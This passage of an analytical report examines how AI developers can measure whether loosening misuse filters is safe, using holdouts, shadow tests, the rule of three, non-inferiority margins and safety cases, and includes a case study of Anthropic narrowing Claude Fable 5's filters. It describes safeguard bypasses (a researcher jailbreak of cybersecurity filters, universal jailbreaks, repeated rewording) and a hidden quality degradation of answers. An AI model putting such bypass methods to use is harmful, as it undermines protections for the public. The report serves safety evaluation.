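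Doctors may keep taking some precautions out of habit after a rule stops requiring them. Sarpatwari and colleagues interviewed 31 doctors who prescribed drugs with strict safety programmes, and most thought the rules had little effect on what they did, though one admitted, "We probably would be a little slacker than that." Nearly all of them worked at academic medical centres, and several thought the programmes helped less experienced doctors more. After the ambrisentan rule ended, 71 per cent of new patients still had a test before starting the drug, but only 37 per cent had one before their first refill.

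The study cannot show how doctors would behave if a drug remained dangerous, because the FDA lifted the ambrisentan rule on evidence that the tests were hardly needed. Doctors who stopped testing may have believed that evidence. The researchers also did not measure liver injuries.

When no natural experiment is available, the FDA's 2019 guidance suggests comparing the drug with a similar one that has no REMS, or comparing its rate of harm with the rate in similar patients generally or in the original trials. It advises caution with all of these comparisons, since the groups may differ in ways unrelated to the programme.

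An AI developer might get a natural experiment by accident. If a bug switches off a fraud filter for six hours, the developer can compare requests from those hours with requests from the same hours in other weeks to see what the filter normally stops. But few people will have known about the bug, so the comparison leaves out those the filter had already deterred from asking. Publicly switching the filter off in one country but not its neighbour would capture more of this deterrence, although users can disguise where they are. In either case, the developer may never learn what people did with the answers.

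### Randomised holdouts

A developer can also create the comparison deliberately with a randomised holdout, in which it relaxes a safeguard for randomly chosen users and keeps it for the rest. If the groups are large enough, a difference in harm between them is very probably due to the safeguard.

A randomised trial of removing the safeguard suits harms that are fairly common and that the developer can detect and put right. For example, a company could choose a random 2 per cent of customers who agree to take part and let its shopping agent pay without asking them first. It would refund any mistakes and count disputed payments both in this group and in the group whose agent still asks.

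A holdout is a bad way to test a filter that blocks help with weapons. It would mean giving dangerous help to strangers to see what they did with it, without the consent of the possible victims. Serious attacks are also so rare that the trial would probably record none in either group, however well the filter worked.

Attackers can also spoil the randomisation. If 5 per cent of accounts have no filter, someone who opens 20 accounts has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one without a filter. Assigning individual requests at random would be worse, because an attacker could repeat a request until it went unfiltered. Limiting the trial to users whose identity the developer has checked would reduce the problem, but the result would apply only to users like them.

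### Shadow mode and replayed requests

In shadow mode, a safeguard records what it would have blocked without blocking it. A developer considering a looser classifier can keep the old one active and run the new one in shadow mode on the same live traffic. Suppose that out of a million requests, the old classifier blocks 12,000 and the new one would allow 8,100 of those. Experts can then read a random sample of 500 from the 8,100. If 2 are harmful, the new classifier would let through roughly 32 more harmful requests per million, though such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

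The developer can also answer this question by replaying logged requests through both versions and examining the ones on which they disagree. It can test dozens of versions on the same requests before releasing any of them to users. These comparisons are probably the best evidence that a new classifier blocks fewer harmless questions.

Both methods cover only what people asked while the old safeguard was on. The log contains nothing from people whom the safeguard deterred. It also lacks the later parts of the conversations that matter most, because users who were refused either left or rephrased the question. Someone planning a crime might have asked thirty more questions, each fairly innocent alone, if the first had been answered, and replaying the first question cannot recover the others.

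A developer can capture those later questions by putting the old classifier into shadow mode. Users then get their answers, and the classifier only records which ones it would have blocked. But this removes the safeguard in practice, so it makes sense only for harms the developer is prepared to risk.

### Expert attacks on both versions

Most logged requests come from people who were not trying hard to get past the filter. To learn how a change would affect determined attackers, the developer can hire experts to attack the old and new versions. The comparison is fair only if the experts have the same tasks and the same amount of time for each version. Half of them should start with the old version and half with the new, because tricks they learn on the first will help them with the second.

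If the experts get usable help on 2 of 40 harmful tasks with the old version and 9 of 40 with the new one, the developer has good reason to think the change weakens the safeguard, even if replayed requests showed almost no difference. The test estimates e against skilled opponents, but it cannot estimate A because it doesn't measure how many such people exist or what they would do with the help. Even if the experts fail with both versions, someone with more time or a newer technique may still succeed.

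### Comparison with weaker models

A safeguard prevents little harm if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. To test this, a developer can compare its system, with the safeguard relaxed, to weaker models that anyone can already use. It might recruit volunteers with similar training, randomly assign each one to its system or a weaker model, and give them all a harmless task that requires the same skills as the dangerous one. If the volunteers using the developer's system do no better, relaxing the safeguard could cause only a little extra harm.

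The task has to be long enough to show where the stronger system helps. Comparing single answers would miss a case where two models answer textbook questions equally well but only one can work out why an experiment failed.

The choice of which system to compare against also matters. A model that people have downloaded to their own computers will stay available, but a rival's online service may have better safeguards next month. The reasoning can also become circular if every company justifies looser rules by pointing to what the others allow. They can then all relax their safeguards in turn without anyone asking whether the shared level of protection is adequate.

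### Safeguards that overlap

A safeguard can look unnecessary because another one catches the same cases. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests to a model that has both trained refusals and a classifier. The model refuses 950. The classifier flags 940 of those, plus 45 of the 50 that the model would have answered, so 5 get through. Removing the classifier would let 50 through instead of 5, even though a reviewer might reasonably call it redundant because about 95 per cent of its blocks duplicate a refusal.

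Even a classifier that catches nothing extra today may be needed later. If the developer retrains the model to be more helpful and the refusals then stop only 800 of the 1,000 requests, the classifier would have to catch the other 200. It could also be needed if someone publishes a trick that gets past the refusals but not the classifier. The developer can check for this by switching off each safeguard in turn on a test copy of the system and repeating the expert attacks each time.

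A test of whether safety depends on a safeguard goes out of date when another safeguard changes. For example, a developer might remove a classifier this year because the model's refusals catch nearly everything, then weaken the refusals next year based on a test it ran while the classifier was still in place. Each decision would have had evidence behind it, but together they would leave the system with little protection.

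The other layer may also belong to somebody else. A developer may be right that its fraud filter adds little because banks stop most suspicious payments, but a bank can change its checks without telling the developer.

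## How much data is enough when the harm is rare

Holdouts, shadow tests and replayed requests all produce a count of harms. When the harm is rare, that count is often zero, but a zero alone doesn't show that relaxing the safeguard is safe. The strength of this evidence depends on how many uses the developer checked, and it can be calculated by hand.

### What a count of zero can rule out

Suppose a system causes a harm in an unknown share of sessions, p. If sessions are independent, the chance that n in a row pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 in 100, ten sessions in a row would pass without harm about 90 per cent of the time, but 300 in a row would do so only about 5 per cent of the time. After 300 sessions without harm, we can therefore be fairly confident that p is below 1 in 100.

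To get the same kind of limit for any number of sessions, find the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a harm has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

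If a developer finds no harms in 30,000 sessions, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 1 in 10,000. On a service with 10 million sessions a day, that rate would mean 1,000 harms a day. To lower the bound to one harm a day, the developer would need 30 million sessions without harm. The service would handle that many in three days, but somebody would have to check every one for harm.

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate may be lower, or even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which explains the rule to drug-safety staff, warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. If only 300 people have tried an AI feature and no harm was seen, the bound is 1 in 100 however harmless the feature is, because 300 people are too few to establish a lower one.

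The rule also assumes that reviewers would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who finds zero cases to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long. If a developer's reviewers notice only one harm in ten, a count of zero in 30,000 sessions gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. Repeat users also weaken the bound. If 200 people account for all 30,000 sessions and the danger depends mostly on who is asking, the developer has closer to 200 observations than 30,000. If the safeguard was on throughout, the bound applies only to the system with the safeguard on.

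A study can't count on seeing zero cases when the harm also has other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients developed liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 cases were expected among such patients from other causes, so the study added a comparison group.

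### Testing for an acceptable increase

Suppose a shopping agent buys the wrong thing in 1 order in 1,000, and its developer wants to stop asking customers to confirm. An ordinary statistical test would check whether the error rate differs between customers who confirm and customers who don't. Finding no difference would prove little, because a small enough test will nearly always miss a real one.

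A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new version is worse by at least a stated amount, and the data have to rule this out. That amount, called the non-inferiority margin, is the largest increase in harm that people have agreed in advance to accept. The developer measures the difference in harm between the two groups and calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The new version passes if the whole range lies below the margin. A version that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing.

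If the margin is 5 extra mistakes per 10,000 orders, a new version passes with a measured increase of 1 mistake and a range from 2 fewer to 4 more. A second version fails with no measured increase and a range from 7 fewer to 7 more. Its measured result is better than the first version's, but its test was too small to rule out an unacceptable increase.

FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to use the method to show that a drug works, but expressly excludes using it to assess safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) does cover safety, where the aim is to rule out an unacceptably large increase in the risk of a side effect.

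Both agencies warn about careless data. Sloppy work tends to hide real differences between treatments, which can make a good drug fail an ordinary trial but let a bad one pass a non-inferiority trial. Similarly, an AI developer that logs complaints poorly in both groups will find that the groups look alike, as will one that compares two fraud filters in a month with very few fraud attempts. A developer can guard against this by adding known fraudulent requests to both streams and checking that the test detects them.

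### Who should set the margin

The FDA starts from what the older treatment achieves, because a new drug that loses all of that benefit is no better than a placebo. For reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, the agency looked at earlier trials of the older drug streptokinase, which had cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1 after allowing for chance. It decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the trial had to rule out a 1.05-point increase in the death rate.

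If a filter prevents 2 frauds per 10,000 payments, a margin that allows 2 more frauds per 10,000 would let the developer remove the filter entirely. The margin has to be well below what the safeguard prevents, so the developer first needs a rough independent estimate of how much it prevents.

How far below to set the margin is a matter of judgement. FDA generally expects a stricter margin when failure means irreversible harm, such as death. The European Medicines Agency recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. It also objects to choosing whatever margin an affordable trial can meet, and says an applicant in that position should admit that it cannot reach the expected standard.

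The two agencies differ on whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. FDA allows it for a drug that is, for instance, easier to tolerate. The European draft does not accept assumed advantages as a reason at the planning stage and leaves them for the overall weighing of benefits and risks. The European approach suits AI better, because relaxing a safeguard always adds convenience, and a developer could use convenience to justify almost any margin. The developer also gains from a wide margin while other people bear much of the extra harm, so those people, or someone acting for them, should have a say in the margin before any results arrive. Their representative might be a consumer body for mistaken purchases and a public health authority for biological weapons.

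Some statisticians dislike the emphasis on margins. In *Superiority and non-inferiority*, Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018) discuss an HIV trial with a margin of 12 percentage points. The trial showed that the newer treatment was at most 4.7 points worse, which is far more useful than knowing only that it passed. But they accept that a licensing agency has to make a yes-or-no decision and is right to demand a margin in advance. Relaxing a safeguard is a similar decision, so it makes sense to fix the margin in advance and still publish the whole range.

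### How many users the test needs

For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

Here p is the true rate of harm, which the formula assumes is the same in both groups, and M is the margin. The 1.96 corresponds to a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin. The 1.28 corresponds to 90 per cent power, which is the chance that a version that is truly no worse will pass. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* use a more general form of this formula.

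For the shopping agent, p is 0.001 and M is 0.0005. Each group therefore needs about 10.5 × 0.001998 / 0.0005², or about 84,000 customers, if each places one order. Halving the margin would quadruple that to about 336,000.

The table keeps the margin at half the rate of harm and makes the harm rarer.

| Rate of harm | Margin | People per group | Harms expected per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 8,300 | 83 |
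| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 84,000 | 84 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 8.4 million | 84 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 million | 840 million | 84 |

The last column hardly changes. To exclude a 50 per cent increase, the developer has to let about 84 harms happen in each group, however rare the harm is. That is acceptable for mistaken purchases, which a shop can refund, but nobody would run the test for poisonings.

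The figure of 84,000 is also optimistic because it assumes no increase in harm, and loosening a safeguard usually lets a little more through. If the agent's true error rate rose from 1 to 1.2 per 1,000, well inside the margin, the developer would need about 257,000 customers per group for the same chance of passing. A developer that plans for 84,000 may see an acceptable change fail the test and then be tempted to widen the margin.

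The formula relies on an approximation that works poorly when a test records only a few harms. Julious and Campbell (2012), in *Tutorial in Biostatistics*, recommend exact methods for rare events. In one of their examples, which aims to distinguish an expected rate of 10 per cent in a single group from 5 per cent, the approximation gives a sample size of 264 people and the exact calculation gives 316.

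### Weighing missed requests against wrong blocks

A non-inferiority test covers only the harm, so the developer also has to count what users gain to decide whether a change is worth making. For example, a classifier might screen 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful.

| Version | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | about 200,000 |
| Looser | 3 | about 30,000 |

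The looser version blocks about 170,000 fewer harmless requests and lets 2 more harmful ones through, or 85,000 fewer wrong blocks for each extra miss. Relaxing the safeguard is therefore worthwhile only if a missed request does less harm than about 85,000 wrong blocks. If a wrong block wastes a dollar's worth of a user's time, the break-even point is $85,000 of harm per missed request.

Suppose the classifier stops a chatbot from writing obscene verses about politicians, and each verse it misses costs $1,000 in complaints and apologies. Relaxing the classifier saves $170,000 and costs $2,000, so the strict version was a mistake.

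Suppose the same classifier, with the same error rates, blocks help with a pathogen. An attack does $10 billion of damage, and one missed request in 1,000 leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Each miss then costs $10 million on average, and relaxing the safeguard loses $20 million to save $170,000. The change would pay only if fewer than about one missed request in 118,000 led to an attack. By the rule of three, showing from experience that the rate is that low would take more than 350,000 missed requests with no attacks.

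The break-even figure is uncertain because it depends on a small difference in misses, 1 for the strict version and 3 for the looser one. With only 100 harmful requests, a classifier that missed 3 could have a true miss rate from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. If the looser version actually misses 8 more per 100 than the strict one, the break-even falls from 85,000 wrong blocks to about 21,000. A developer can narrow the range by having experts write several thousand harmful test requests, though real attackers may word theirs differently.

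A wrong block might also cost less, say ten cents instead of a dollar, if the system passes blocked questions to a weaker model that answers most of them adequately. The break-even then drops to $8,500 per miss. A developer that has already softened a safeguard this way has less to gain from loosening it further.

A developer who compares only two versions can also overlook a better one between them. Suppose a middle setting misses 2 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 50,000 harmless ones. Moving from strict to middle avoids 150,000 wrong blocks for one extra miss, while moving from middle to loose avoids only 20,000 for another. If one miss is as bad as 50,000 wrong blocks, moving from strict to loose looks worthwhile, but the developer should stop at the middle setting.

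### Where counting fails

Attackers adapt, but these calculations treat harmful requests as though they arrived at random, the way side effects do. When a classifier misses 3 harmful requests in 100, the people who sent those 3 learn what worked. If one of them posts the wording online, the same classifier could miss 60 in 100 the next month. Even a record of 30 million clean sessions is no evidence of how the classifier would handle a trick that nobody had tried yet.

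Attackers can also keep trying. If each rewording of a question had an independent 3 per cent chance of getting past the safeguard, someone who tried 50 versions would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one success.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to forecast rare harms from a small test that would otherwise give only a pass or a fail. A model's answers vary, so a question it almost always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in several thousand tries. They estimated this chance for each question in a set, then used the ten riskiest to project the chance for the worst question in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

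These forecasts can give a developer warning of a failure before it happens, which the rule of three cannot. But they were too low about a third of the time. The method also assumes that questions after release come from the same source as the test questions, and that attackers do not adapt. Both assumptions are doubtful just after a developer announces that it has relaxed a safeguard.

Delay also makes rare harms hard to count. A customer notices a mistaken purchase within weeks, but someone who gets help with a weapon may take a year to use it, and investigators may never connect the attack to a chatbot. A developer that counts incidents for 90 days after relaxing a biology filter will very likely count none, whether or not the change was safe. The FDA required 15 years of follow-up after CAR-T therapy for a similar reason.

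Some harms are also so severe that even one incident would be unacceptable. The European Medicines Agency's advice about unaffordable trials applies here too, so the developer should say that incident counts cannot determine whether to relax the safeguard and look for another kind of evidence.

### Arguing from ability and effort

When harmful incidents are too rare to give a useful count, the developer has to argue from what the system can do and how hard it is to misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats these as separate arguments. The first, an inability argument, relies on testing the model on tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. If the model fails with its safeguards off, the safeguards are preventing little and the developer has a strong case for relaxing them. The testing has to be thorough, because a capable model may fail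 if it is prompted badly. If the model passes, the developer has to show that the remaining safeguards are enough.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how long attackers take to get past safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of a plausible attack. Paid testers then try to get each one answered, and graders score every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This gives a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they got answered within a given number of hours.

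Account bans would repeatedly interrupt such a test, so the testers keep their accounts and take a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check, and that time sets the penalty.

The time testers need to beat a safeguard is more informative than their success rate for deciding whether to relax it. Suppose testers eventually beat both the old and new versions of a filter. The success rate is the same for both, but if the old version took three weeks to beat and the new one takes an afternoon, the change has removed most of the protection.

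### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. British nuclear regulators formally introduced the idea in 1965, and other dangerous industries adopted it. The author divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence or expert judgement. A reviewer can then see which claims are well supported and which would make the whole argument fail if they were wrong.

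The example by Clymer and colleagues is the most detailed one for misuse safeguards. It builds on the AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a five-step plan from a British government body. Their main claim is that the system, with its safeguards, does not add more than a set amount of expected harm, T. To connect this to the attack tests, they use an "uplift model", which in simplified form is

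risk = a × D × s

Here a is the number of attempts people make each year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, and s is the average chance of success, given how long people are willing to keep trying. Uplift is the risk with the system available minus the risk without it.

The safeguards reduce s by using up an attacker's time. Suppose an amateur needs answers to 300 questions and can use 5 a day, so the project takes 60 days with no safeguards. Getting past a strict classifier adds 90 days, for a total of 150, while getting past a looser one adds 20, for a total of 80. If 10 per cent of such people would persist for 150 days and 40 per cent for 80, relaxing the classifier quadruples the number who finish. That is acceptable as long as the new total stays below T.

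Clymer and colleagues would have testers keep looking for weaknesses after release, partly by buying tricks on black markets, and give the developer a month to respond if the risk is heading past the threshold T. To check that a month is short enough, they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for almost any question. With their example figures, the risk took three months to reach T. A developer that has relaxed a safeguard starts closer to T, so it would probably have less time.

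They describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It also fits some dangers poorly. If an attacker needs only a few answers, or can cause harm within days, the safeguards can't delay the attacker much and the developer has no time to respond. The model also keeps the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out people the stricter filter had deterred.

The argument also includes the claim that the developer will keep or improve its safeguards for as long as the system is available. Relaxing a safeguard makes that claim false, so the developer can no longer cite the safety case it wrote at release and has to redo the parts that relied on the old safeguard.

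### What critics say about safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. Engineers in aviation or nuclear power begin the case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers, they argue, tend to write it once the model exists and claim it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because of decisions throughout their design, they write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They fear "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made.

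That danger is at least as great when a developer relaxes a safeguard, because the developer usually starts with a change it wants to make. The criticism applies less to Clymer and colleagues' example, in which the developer keeps testing after release and commits to acting on the results. But the example barely covers choices made during training, such as leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. Those choices might make a later relaxation safer than any filter could.

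Feakins and colleagues also discuss two criticisms of safety cases in general. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case exists to gather evidence about risk throughout a system's life, so both objections are to safety cases done badly. The reply fairly describes good practice in other industries, but it does not remove Greenblatt's worry, since people who set out to argue that something is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. It would help to ask someone outside the developer to write the strongest case against relaxing the safeguard.

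Outside review is useful only if the reviewers know what the safety case is for. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme, meaning secretly work against their developers. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the argument in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had intended it only as research.

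Methods are still immature. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) judged that developers could already write rudimentary safety cases but would need major research advances to write them for future systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found little guidance on how to use the results of a risk analysis in a safety case. It also asks how developers could apply more consistent criteria for acceptable risk. T serves the same purpose as a non-inferiority margin. In Clymer and colleagues' example, it may come from the developer's own safety policy, so the company that wants to relax the safeguard may also choose T.

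## How Anthropic narrowed the misuse filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 several times in the months after launch and publicly explained most of the changes. This is the best-documented case so far of a developer loosening a misuse filter, and it shows what evidence a company offers when it sets its own standard of proof.

### What Anthropic knew at launch

Anthropic released the model in two forms on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure critical software. Fable 5, the public version, is the same model with extra classifiers. These screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and for work on building the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic's apps sent blocked requests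 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and showed the user a notice.

In the system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic (2026) described the tests behind the biology block. In one test, six pairs, each a biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to defend crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. The biologist was an expert in plant disease in three pairs and a general microbiologist in the other three. Two of the pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease expert. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

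Other results were less alarming. Five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The groups were small, and the graders' estimate cannot replace a control group. The results are a good reason for caution, but they provide little evidence of how broad the filter had to be.

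Anthropic made the filter very broad in order to launch sooner, and wrote in the system card that it would work on the filter's precision after launch. Anthropic therefore planned from the start to loosen the filter.

Paid attacks on the safeguards had failed to produce a universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Quartz reported that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside groups had also found none in thousands of hours of attacks on the models.

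The filters affected some users much more than others. Biologists could barely use the model, though a programmer might hardly notice the biology filter. Anthropic estimated that the filters would activate in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. But *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused nearly 100 per cent of the biology and cybersecurity questions posed by the testing firm Vals AI. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that the model fell back in about 8 per cent of cases across a broad set of tasks, and most of these were science questions.

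### A restriction users could not see

Anthropic had hidden one of the restrictions from users. When someone asked for help with frontier AI development, such as designing a system to train a large model, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what users ask or openly refuse.

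Anthropic apologised within two days and made the restriction visible. Restricted requests now fall back openly to an Opus model, as biology requests do. Anthropic kept the restriction, partly for national security reasons. It told Fortune (2026) that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

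Showing users when a safeguard acts gives the developer better evidence about it, though it does not relax the safeguard. Users who see a fallback notice can report a mistake. If the safeguard quietly worsens the answer instead, they will probably blame the model or their own question, so the developer hears few complaints and may conclude that the safeguard bothers nobody.

### The export order and the evidence that ended it

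On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models, barring foreign nationals from using them anywhere in the world. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Yet agencies in the same government department had tested the model and approved its launch only days earlier, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

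The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, before the model's return, the company gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given the researchers nothing they could not have got elsewhere.

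This is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the bypass, because the same method might have produced something more dangerous on a harder target. Anthropic replied that the method bypassed the filters only for requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. A high score is unsurprising because Anthropic built the classifier specifically to block that technique, and the score does not measure how well it would block a different one. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, but did not say how many more.

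The most independent evidence came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Its researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic gave no figures from those tests. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear how much the new classifier contributed to the decision to lift the controls.

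### The August change to the biology filter

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It first revised the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what it should block, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules. Anthropic then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it "would still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research that could serve either medicine or weapons. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent across its products.

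The new filter allowed everyday health and classroom questions and let doctors get more help with clinical work. It still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

By then, a better model, Claude Opus 5, had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. A virologist whose question the filter blocked in August probably got a better answer than she would have in June, but so did anyone with bad intentions. Anthropic says Opus 5 cannot help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can. Still, a safeguard that passes requests to a weaker model becomes a little looser whenever the developer upgrades that model, even if the filter stays the same.

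*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change more bluntly than Anthropic, which called it an improvement. Both descriptions are fair, because the update corrected errors and also shrank the safety margin.

When it announced the change, Anthropic repeated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. It did not argue that the model had turned out to be less dangerous than it feared. The case for the change therefore depended on the new filter catching nearly as many dangerous requests as the old one, which a developer can measure by replaying past requests and having experts attack the filter.

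### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic published no such measurement in August. The announcement gives no rate of missed harmful requests for either version of the filter and no results from attacks on the new one. It names no outside reviewer and gives no information on how many experts commented on the rules or whether any objected. Anthropic set no date for reporting back and named no event that would make it restore the old filter. It may have had good unpublished results, but the only indication outsiders have is the word "generally".

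The 85 per cent figure doesn't measure how many dangerous questions the new filter still blocks. Suppose the old filter blocked 100,000 biology questions a week, 20 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 15,000. Those 15,000 might include all 20 dangerous questions or only five, and the reduction would be 85 per cent in both cases.

A company has some reason for secrecy here, since a list of the requests that the filters miss would help attackers. An overall miss rate or a statement from an outside tester would help them much less. Anthropic has also published this kind of evidence before. Its May 2025 safeguards report has a section on the results of large-scale attacks by human testers on earlier classifiers.

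Anthropic offered better evidence the next time it loosened the filters. In September, it released Fable 5.1 with narrower cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that two outside organisations and Gray Swan, a company that ran automated attacks, had tested them.

| Change | Effect on users | Evidence about harm | Outside involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: cybersecurity filter tightened | More harmless requests blocked; no figure | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards |
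| August: biology filter narrowed | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Filter "generally" still triggers; no figure | Unnamed experts commented on the rules |
| September: cybersecurity filter narrowed | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, a programming tool | No critical-severity bypass found | Two unnamed organisations and Gray Swan tested the safeguards |

In June, Anthropic gave a figure for the harm it was preventing but none for the burden on users. In August and September, it gave figures for the burden on users but none for the harm it was preventing. Each time, it published a number only for what had improved, so nobody outside the company can compare a change's benefits with its drawbacks.

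In June, Anthropic promised to give US government officials early access to major new models and their safeguards. It also promised to share any safeguards it built in response to a serious bypass so that others could test them. Neither promise clearly applies when Anthropic loosens a filter on a model it has already released.

Later statements do not include the missing figures either. In September Anthropic described the biology result as 85 per cent fewer blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which is not the same as 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks overall. The announcement includes no attack test of the narrowed biology filter. The same month, Anthropic said that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. This is useful evidence that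 people try to use the models this way, but a count of blocked attempts does not show how many others succeeded.

### A severity scale with a moving baseline

Part of the September change was a change of policy, although Anthropic described it as a reduction in false positives. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in software, but it still isn't allowed to write code to exploit them. Anthropic had explained its reasoning in a draft published after Fable 5 returned in July. The draft sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups.

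Anthropic meant to block the most dangerous group of requests, such as those for writing ransomware, for everybody. It also meant to block "high-risk dual use" work, such as breaking into a network to test its defences, until it could reliably identify the professionals who do this legitimately. In a lower-risk group, it expected to allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin. It meant to allow the last group, which includes fixing known bugs.

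Searching for vulnerabilities could fall into either of the middle groups. Anthropic considered a search low-risk if other widely available models could find the flaw, because defenders would gain more than attackers, and high-risk if only Fable 5 could find it. Anthropic did not mention this distinction in the September announcement, so it is unclear whether Fable 5.1 may now look for flaws that no other model can find.

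The draft also proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Developers and governments had no agreed way to tell a trivial bypass from an emergency, as the events of June had made painfully clear. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A bypass receives points on four questions:

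- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

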